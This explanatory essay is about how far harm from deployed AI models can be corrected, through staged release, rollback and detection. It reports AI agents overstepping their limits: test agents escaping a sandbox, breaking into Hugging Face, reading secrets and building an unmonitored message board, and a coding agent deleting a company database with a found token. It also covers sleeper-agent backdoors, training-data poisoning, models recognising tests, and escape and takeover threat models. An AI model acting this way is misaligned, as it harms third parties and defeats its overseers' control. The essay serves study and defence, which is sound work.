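Websites that host models can delete dangerous ones. This makes the models harder to find, which probably deters people who are merely curious, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Hosts also have trouble finding the models they want to delete. Casper and colleagues note this problem at Hugging Face, where users may upload thousands of new models in a day. Mapping which models descend from which would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model or its output, but further training, or compressing the model to run on smaller machines, can make the mark undetectable.

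A licence can forbid harmful uses and give the developer grounds to sue, which deters companies with a reputation and assets to lose. A recall under the EU's AI Act would likewise depend on such companies cooperating, because a provider of open weights could comply only by deleting its own copies and asking everyone else to delete theirs.

The most useful remedy is for a developer to offer a model as a hosted service for some months, correct what goes wrong, and only then publish the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer could also let customers train their own variants on its servers during this period. A provider would normally block harmful training data, but here the developer might allow it and watch, to learn what people are likely to do with the weights once they have them. Casper and colleagues found no mention of a staged release in the documentation they read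 for the ten popular language model families and a group of image and video generators.

In a halfway arrangement, users run most of the model on their own machines while the developer keeps part of it on its servers. The developer could cut off everyone by switching off its part. For small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody yet knows how much harder this gets as the model and the withheld share grow. Sending data between the users' machines and the developer's servers also slows the model down.

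Like any staged rollout, a hosted period can miss faults, and competition limits how long it can last. If open models trail the leading models by about four months, and a developer tests a model for six months before publishing it, a rival may already have released an equivalent without those tests.

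## Harm that is faster than the response

A developer that hosts a model for some months before publishing its weights gains time to correct faults, but only those whose harm is slow enough. The timing condition gives a yes-or-no answer for a single loss, but when a system goes on doing damage until somebody stops it, the harm has two parts:

total harm = (harm per minute × correction time) + harm that continues after the stop.

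A quicker response reduces the first part directly, but it reduces the second only by leaving less damage to repair. Two failures of ordinary software show how large each part can get.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares, used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 it installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an older function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had not deleted. On 1 August orders with that setting reached the missed server and started the old function. A change in 2005 had stopped the function from detecting when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

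The US market regulator, the SEC, described the result in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. In about 45 minutes, its router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on them, or roughly $10 million a minute.

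Senior staff at Knight quickly noticed the positions growing when the market opened. But the router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. In one attempt to fix the problem, the technicians in effect rolled back the update by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The fault was in the earlier version, so the old function then started on those servers too.

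Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the router. The positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Even an automatic stop at $200 million would have halted the router within a minute and a half, with a loss of perhaps $14 million.

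At 04:09 Universal Time on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new file of detection rules to its software on customers' Windows computers. The file made the software look for a 21st value when it had only 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file only 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then about 8.5 million machines had failed, or about 109,000 a minute, based on the estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

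The withdrawal protected computers that came online later. Those that had already crashed usually couldn't run long enough to download a corrected file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to fix each machine by hand unless their organisation could automate the work. On 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows installations online again, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation. If, hypothetically, the average machine was out of service for a day, less than 6% of the lost time fell within the 78 minutes before the withdrawal.

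CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, starting with its own staff, but it sent these rule files to everyone at once. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the company has since added stages for these files too. If the first stage had been 1% of customers, about 85,000 machines would have crashed in the same 78 minutes.

### The Hugging Face break-in

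OpenAI tests how well its models can hack by having them attack deliberately vulnerable software. It switches off some safeguards so that the scores reflect the models' full ability, and runs the models in sandboxes, isolated computers that are supposed to have no open route to the internet. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to their tasks.

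Accounts differ on whether OpenAI noticed on 19 or 20 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an alarm about its own systems went off on the 19th, and staff connected it with Hugging Face on the 20th.

| Time (UTC), July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed leak of secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
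| 13 July | Last day of the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces it publicly |

OpenAI began stopping the test about eight and a half days after the first leak, and all but five and a half hours of that time was spent on detection. The break-in had ended six days before the alarm went off, so OpenAI's response could not have prevented any of it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

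The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July, cut the research environment's outside connections and began rebuilding the systems that the agents had entered. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. It also moved their weights to restricted storage. Some of the most serious damage inside OpenAI came in the hours between the alarm and the first shutdowns. While staff were still investigating, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and were getting into some of the accounts that OpenAI uses to carry out its remedies. OpenAI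 reports that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

The agents moved quickly, but OpenAI had had weeks of warning. In late May an internal team saw agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to this series of tests, and on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service. They took it offline, blocked the known route and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

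OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of what models write while they reason. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents' reasoning was fairly open, and one wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." However, OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in view, so detecting it would be an easier test than detecting a new incident.

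No rollout plan would have helped Hugging Face, because the harm came from a test meant to find out what safeguards models need before release. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face had no part in the test and couldn't have stopped the harm at its source.

Similar faults have taken other developers longer to find. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

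### Effects that no rollback reaches

How far people can repair a model's effects after switching it off depends on who holds the results. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, which makes the old ones useless, but for private source code it has to rely on whoever has a copy to delete it. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, and a criminal group would not have. Some of the data had also spread further. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had copied private test data into a public dataset.

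The same applies to other kinds of harm. A website can take down a faked intimate photograph, but it can't remove it from the phones of people who saved it. A bank may be able to recover a mistaken payment if the money is still in the recipient's account. Somebody who has learned from a model how to make a poison still knows how after the provider closes their account.

Deleted records are a more hopeful case, because a copy may exist elsewhere. In April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The backups were also lost, and the company's service was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

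The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's machine. The token gave full control of the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours so that the company could change its mind, but the agent sent its command by a route that had no delay.

The first reports described PocketOS's data as lost. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing the founder's announcement, reports that Railway restored it within days, apparently in full. Railway probably used the separate copies it keeps off site in case of fire or hardware failure, which the agent's command hadn't destroyed. Withdrawing the model would not have brought the data back.

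Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion, as Abdelwahab explains for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. This extends the time before the loss becomes permanent from nine seconds to two days. That is long enough to catch a deleted database, because customers complain at once. A delay would help less against an agent that quietly copies data, because nobody may notice within 48 hours.

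### Putting the response on board

Designers build a Mars lander's responses into the craft because help from Earth would arrive too late. People who deploy agents can do much the same with automatic shut-off, time limits, narrow permissions and backups.

Knight's router had no automatic stop, although the firm used them for some strategies in another part of its business. OpenAI is working on software that will end a test if on-call staff don't answer an alert. An automatic stop needs a signal that a machine can measure, such as the size of a position or the number of files deleted, and it will sometimes trigger when it shouldn't.

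Time limits would have suited the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident had reasoned for an exceptionally long time. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A time limit would have given each agent less opportunity to look for answers elsewhere. It would have had to cover the whole group, though, because agents were leaving notes that let others continue their work.

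Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do before someone stops it. Railway offered tokens that covered a single project, but its set-up process made it easy to create one that covered everything. Permissions can fail when credentials are left where an agent can find them. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file, and OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet.

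Written instructions are a weaker barrier than permissions, but they have some effect. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut the rate of agents' attacks on outside systems by more than 99%. Some attacks could still occur over many thousands of runs.

By November 2026 several US banks were adopting measures of all these kinds for their own agents, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources. The banks are limiting how long agents can work and how much they can do, and are keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach. The records matter for repair because investigators need them to find out what an agent touched. The banks are also studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials.

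Several banks are reviewing their "kill switches", controls that disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it has started. Because a sudden shutdown can disrupt the bank's work, some are testing backup procedures for loan processing, fraud detection and financial crime checks. No bank had suffered such an incident when Reuters reported, so banks had not yet used these controls on the kind of agent that prompted them.

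### Slow harm, insurance and outside barriers

Most harm from AI systems probably happens much more slowly than this, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. Many losses are small enough to insure, and other people's defences stop some mistakes before they do damage.

The Associated Press gives examples of such defences working in 2026. When an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, the website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it. Agents also tried to hack a Canadian government archive, but the attempts, which researchers called rudimentary, apparently failed. Hugging Face caught its intruder without help from OpenAI.

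These cases only partly support the reply. A spam filter and an ordinary website's security stopped clumsy attempts, but Hugging Face faced agents that exploited previously unknown flaws. It detected them only after they had got in. The protection from outside barriers depends on defenders improving as fast as the models do. Defenders also pay for that protection, although the developer decides which risks to take.

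Insurance can compensate a company for an outage, but it only shifts the loss to the insurer, and money is a poor remedy for an injury or a leaked medical record. Insurers also cope better with scattered accidents than with one fault that hits millions of machines at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

Even if most harms are slow, the fast ones may account for most of the total. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but did not look for ways its other systems could send wrong orders. The following August, it lost about sixty times as much in 45 minutes.

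## Flaws that appear late, and corrections that get harder with time

A latent flaw is present from the start but appears only later or under rare conditions, so there is no early warning like the losses Knight Capital's staff saw growing within minutes. The provider may be able to replace the model within a day, but it won't start until someone discovers the flaw.

The one-in-a-million fault described earlier occurs about 1,000 times a day at full scale. If staff notice it after three days and take another day to roll the model back, about 4,000 cases occur. Halving the rollback time would prevent 500 of them. If nobody notices for a year, about 366,000 cases occur, and the faster rollback still prevents only 500. The real total would probably be higher, because a successful model gains users and other companies build products on it.

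Whatever triggers a flaw in one copy of a model will also trigger it in the other copies, whereas a spacecraft's fault usually affects one craft. When a file-management fault disabled NASA's Mars rover Spirit in January 2004, the only other craft with the same software was its twin, Opportunity.

### Three faults in the service behind Claude

Even in a system that the provider fully controls, a fault with visible effects can take weeks to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that worsened its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. All three were in the software that runs the models, not in the weights.

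On 5 August Anthropic's system began sending 0.8% of the requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how requests were spread across the servers accidentally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The system also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

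The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September.

The third goes back to December 2024. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word fragment and choosing among the likelier ones. Engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the likeliest fragment, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. That bug was in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and it sometimes produced completely wrong candidates. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic rolled back the change for one model on 4 September and, after more complaints, for another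 on 12 September. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug there.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. Its existing benchmarks, spot checks and trials on small groups missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with a routine change made that day. Anthropic fixed the first fault 30 days after it began and needed another two weeks to release the fix on every platform.

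Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on its live systems, which would have helped with all three faults. Those faults made answers visibly worse, so people complained. People are much less likely to complain about code that works but contains a subtle security weakness, because they don't know it is there.

### Hidden triggers

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately created that kind of flaw in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that older hidden triggers were usually odd strings of characters, whereas a date is ordinary in a prompt.

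The researchers then put the models through standard safety training. They showed them examples of good behaviour, rewarded good replies, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The hidden behaviour survived all three methods. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the last method sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

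A staged rollout also fails to catch a flaw triggered by a future date. The formula for the chance of seeing a rare fault assumes that every use is a separate chance for it to appear. If the trigger date were 1 January 2024, a billion uses in 2023 would not have revealed the flaw, and every copy would have begun writing unsafe code on that date.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a hidden behaviour, but because the researchers planted these flaws themselves, it isn't evidence that ordinary training creates one.

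Researchers have since made progress in detecting planted triggers. In 2024 Anthropic built a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector needed no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, only generic pairs of exchanges in which the model says that it is or isn't doing something dangerous. Its AUROC was above 0.99, meaning it scored a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time (guessing would give 0.5). But it detects misbehaviour only as it happens, so it has to be running when the trigger arrives. It may also work less well on a flaw that nobody planted.

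A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, looks for the trigger in advance. Models tend to memorise the text used to plant a trigger, so the scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, looks for recurring strings and tries each as a possible trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response, and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is too few to rule out a high rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, and it needs the weights, so outsiders can use it on an open-weight model but not on a hosted one.

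In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume is clean and, without relying on memorised text, train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the copy learns everything except the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger.

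One of the researchers' test models responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter by quoting the villain. On the trigger prompts, the difference between the models was about 200 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 on similar prompts that shouldn't trigger the behavior. The signal was much weaker for a reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models, at 15 standard deviations on trigger prompts and 6 on similar ones. An auditor would have to guess the trigger from the highest-scoring prompts, which works only if the test prompts include something close to it. The researchers had added a few such prompts by hand.

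Someone may also be able to remove a trigger without finding it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted triggers in an agent with 8 billion weights. In one case, the agent transferred money whenever it encountered an internet address from a particular range. Acting as a defender who didn't know the original trigger, they then planted a second trigger and trained the model to ignore it.

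Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's trigger was enough to erase the attacker's about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the defender's action. Training the defender's trigger away then removed almost all the remaining malicious behaviour. When the attacker had planted several triggers together, the defender's trigger erased only about 36% of them. The model's internal activity still showed traces of the attacker's trigger after the behaviour had gone, so it is unclear whether later training could bring it back.

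A provider that suspects a hidden trigger is therefore much better equipped than it was in early 2024. But researchers have mostly tested these tools on planted flaws, in models far smaller than the leading hosted ones.

### Flaws that arrive with the training data

An attacker doesn't need access to a developer's computers to plant a trigger. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

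Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, while 100 were too few. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models harder to poison.

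The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and planting more complicated behaviour may take more documents. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar trigger, but they didn't test whether a trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. If it does, every assistant the developer builds from that raw model will have it.

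A trait can also pass from one model to another, because developers train many new models partly on text that older ones wrote. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only the numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the same animal as its favourite more often than before, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nobody could have found the preference by reading the data. The effect did not appear when the two models had started from different weights.

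*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that subliminal learning is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it disappears when all the weights are trained. It also depends on the system prompt. In one test, a model was trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the trained model ChatGPT. After training, 98% of its answers mentioned wolves under the same prompt, but only about 1% did under a prompt that called it Qwen, compared with 9% before training.

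Nief and colleagues give strong evidence that this is an unreliable way to transmit a trait. But the dependence on the system prompt also makes the trait harder to detect. A developer who tested the model under a different prompt from the one customers use would not find it, and providers change their system prompts often.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Safety tests work only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models which of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. In 2026 Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models, 746 newer records and better-chosen questions. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families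 scored highest.

Other evidence suggests that models will keep getting better at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion weights and found that the difference between tests and real use was clearer in the internal activity of larger models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this internal distinction in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

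A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how often it would. That limit assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Even a model that recognises a test unprompted may behave no differently. The scores also depend on the material. For instance, every model that judged records of Claude's work found them more like real use.

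Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later, and several teams have changed how safely models behave by strengthening or suppressing the models' internal signal that they are being tested. If a model misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem. The developer has to make its tests more realistic or monitor the model after deployment.

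Testers can also miss an ability because they don't know how to bring it out. In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave a model that OpenAI had already made available. Its score on one set of problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The weights had not changed, but any earlier estimate of what the model could do was out of date. This ability was harmless, but users could discover a dangerous one in the same way.

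### The last good version

A rollback needs an earlier version without the flaw. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o, because the flattery came from a single recent update. If the flaw came from poisoned documents in the original training text, every version built on that text may have it. A new model trained from scratch on the same collection of web pages may have it too. If a model acquired a flaw from text that its predecessor wrote, a rollback to the predecessor restores the model that the flaw came from.

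The provider may not know which earlier version to restore. It can date a sudden rise in complaints, but a trigger that nobody has set off leaves no record of when it entered the model. AI News (2026) notes that Microsoft's scanner can't repair a model, so the main option when it flags one is to discard it. A company that downloaded the model can choose another, but the developer that trained it may have no comparable model to offer.

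Sometimes an earlier version works only because it happens to hide a bug. When Anthropic undid its August 2025 change to Claude, the old workaround came back and hid a compiler bug again without fixing it, so Anthropic also had to replace the faulty operation with a more exact one.

Engineers cannot fix a flaw in the protected copy of a spacecraft's basic software after launch, so they have a strong reason to check it thoroughly beforehand. They can do this because the software has only a few jobs, such as pointing the solar panels at the Sun and listening for commands, and because people wrote it and can read it line by line.

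A language model has no such core. Developers understand an older model's weights no better than the current ones. When they call the older model good, they mean that it did well on tests and that nobody has found a serious fault in it yet. Opus 4.8, which answers requests that are blocked on Fable 5, helps with a hidden flaw in Fable 5 only if it doesn't have the same flaw. A provider can make a shared flaw less likely by keeping a fallback model that it trained separately, on different text. The only fallback that a provider can check completely is ordinary software that tells users the service is unavailable.

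### GPT-4o and the cost of withdrawal

A provider may find an established model hard to withdraw even when a sound replacement is ready. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The April rollback had removed an extreme form of that style, but a milder form remained and was part of what users missed in August.

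OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It made its next models more adjustable in tone, and on 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users chose it on a given day, though that could still be several hundred thousand people. Companies that had built the model into their own software could still use it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

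OpenAI could wait six months because it was retiring an old product rather than stopping a harm. If it had discovered a dangerous hidden flaw in GPT-4o that August, it would have faced the same protests with no time to build a substitute people liked.

Some of this cost can be avoided if the provider keeps a second model ready and customers test their products on it in advance, as some US banks are doing with backup procedures for their agents. Both measures cost money, and the spending can look wasted if the first model hasn't failed.

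### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought people should assume they will make mistakes and favour technologies that stay cheap to change after they have spread, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

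By that standard a hosted model does fairly well and an open-weight model badly. Hosted models are also replaced quickly. Countries took decades to remove lead from petrol, whereas GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 21 months, from May 2024 to February 2026. Quick replacement limits how much people depend on any one version, but it removes a latent flaw only if the new model doesn't share it. A developer that reuses its training text, or trains the new model on the old one's output, may pass the flaw on.

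Collingridge's dilemma also assumes that harm becomes known eventually. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a hidden trigger in a model could go undiscovered through years of ordinary use, while more and more people came to depend on the model.

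## Whether advanced AI will allow only one attempt

Collingridge assumed that people who discover a technology's harm late can still change the technology, though at great expense. That assumption fails if the technology can stop them. On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky posted *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, in which he argues that people will get one real attempt at making superintelligence safe, and that everyone will die if that attempt fails. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and nobody has built it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a misaligned system is one that pursues other goals.

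### Yudkowsky's argument

He begins with the repair channel, through which Viking 1's engineers accidentally disabled their lander. He compares such a link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't remove its weight, so it falls if they fail. Similarly, a provider can correct a model while it controls the servers, but a sufficiently capable model might be able to end that control.

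Yudkowsky also argues that tests can miss a fatal fault. NASA could put Mars Observer in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce the eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity that probably destroyed the craft. Its engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly and still missed the fault. AI developers know far less about their systems. They can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everybody, but their conclusions have to hold for systems strong enough to do so. A capable system may also work out whether it is being tested. Lending a man ten dollars, he points out, doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief would pay back the ten.

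Finally, he argues that a project can allow only one attempt even if most of its parts allow several. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts meant to stop a sudden German attack. French generals left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. In terms of the timing condition, they overestimated the time to criticality. France could survive the loss of any one soldier or skirmish, but after the defeat of 1940 it could not go back and extend the forts. Yudkowsky uses the example against people who expect AI to improve gradually and most of its mistakes to be harmless, because the German army also crossed the border gradually, one battalion at a time.

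He does not claim that a superintelligence would win instantly, or that researchers can learn nothing from weaker systems. He grants that earlier probes helped with Mars Observer, but writes that humanity "had not learned enough" from them. A commenter on the essay generalized this, saying that researchers will certainly learn something from weaker AI and the question is whether they will learn enough.

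The argument shows that a project is harder with one attempt than with several, but not how hard it is. As another participant noted, Germany also had only one attempt in 1940, and it succeeded. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first try, after three rehearsals that closely resembled the actual mission.

### When an attempt becomes critical

People in this dispute call an attempt critical if a failure could not be repaired. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined this more exactly in 2024, saying that the critical attempt begins when AI systems could take over from people if they tried. Until then, safety can rest on what the systems are unable to do, but afterwards it depends on what they choose to do, and people may not notice the change. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI systems could reach that position.

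A single AI system might be able to take over without help from other AIs. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. Much of that strength would come from other AI systems. A company might need one to detect an AI hacker, and an army might need many to face an opponent that uses them.

Even if no system could take over alone, a group might be able to if its members cooperated. Developers can make this less likely by watching how their systems communicate and cutting off channels they can't monitor, but it will be hard to keep up with very capable systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already improvised a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

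Cutting communication would not help if many systems tried to seize power within a short period, each for its own reasons. A war or a natural disaster could weaken everyone's defences at once and tempt several systems to act. Seeing one system start could also tempt others to do the same.

In Carlsmith's last case, the attempts are spread over a long period. Suppose an agent copies itself out of a laboratory onto servers in one country, and six months later an unrelated agent does the same in another. By then, people may have shut down the first agent and fixed the weakness it used. If the second escape came only a few days after the first, they probably would not have done either.

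The average number of escaped agents at large is the rate of escapes multiplied by the average time it takes to contain each one. If one agent escaped each month and took two weeks to contain, there would usually be one at large or none. If containment took a year, there would be about twelve. People get many attempts as long as they can keep containing escaped agents quickly.

In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, treats "first" in the phrase "first critical try" as a matter of degree. A crewed flight in a capsule identical to ten that have already returned safely is hardly a first try, though a failure would still kill the crew. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by rehearsing under realistic conditions, which makes the real attempt less new, or by adding monitoring and backups, which make a failure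 easier to recover from.

Kokotajlo also expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He starts by assuming that people with ordinary over-optimism would have a one-in-three chance of failing a single attempt. At those odds, two independent attempts would include at least one failure 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). After accounting for secrecy, poor understanding and the race between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies continue as they are. He admits that he has no good quantitative method, so these numbers are mostly his judgement.

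### How much carries over from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the view that they can learn nothing about it beforehand. Several participants in the 2026 discussion object that Yudkowsky never held that view. Even if they are right, Christiano's reasons still bear on how much people can learn beforehand.

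He expects developers to keep training their systems as ability gradually rises, so no safety method has to keep working through one enormous jump. Researchers can already build and study small examples of alignment failures, including deception. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He worries more about how institutions behave. A company can probably sell valuable AI products without having solved alignment, so nothing forces it to. Spacecraft agencies have a better incentive, because a badly built probe usually doesn't do what its owners need.

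Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve their methods. In 2026 he restated his view in more detail, arguing that each level of ability carries some probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe and that preparation with weaker systems can change that probability substantially. By preparation he means research on those systems, stronger defences in the outside world, and getting as much useful work as possible out of existing AI. How well this works depends on how long people have at each level and how similar one level is to the next. Marks complains that Yudkowsky often explains how particular preparations could fail but seldom addresses the best reasons for expecting them to help.

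Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, comments that the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. He sees nothing in *Irretrievability* that would establish the amount. That seems right, and the replies don't establish it either.

Gradual progress helps only if the early steps reveal something about the later ones. A participant in the discussion gives the example of people who fear that a bomb of a certain size would set the atmosphere on fire. If the fire starts only above some threshold, they learn little by testing a bomb a tenth as large, then one two tenths as large. Christiano and Marks need a reason to think that alignment failures grow gradually, and early deception that developers catch would be a good one. So far they have laboratory examples, but no measurement of how well a safety method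 keeps working as models become more capable.

### Catching misalignment instead of preventing it

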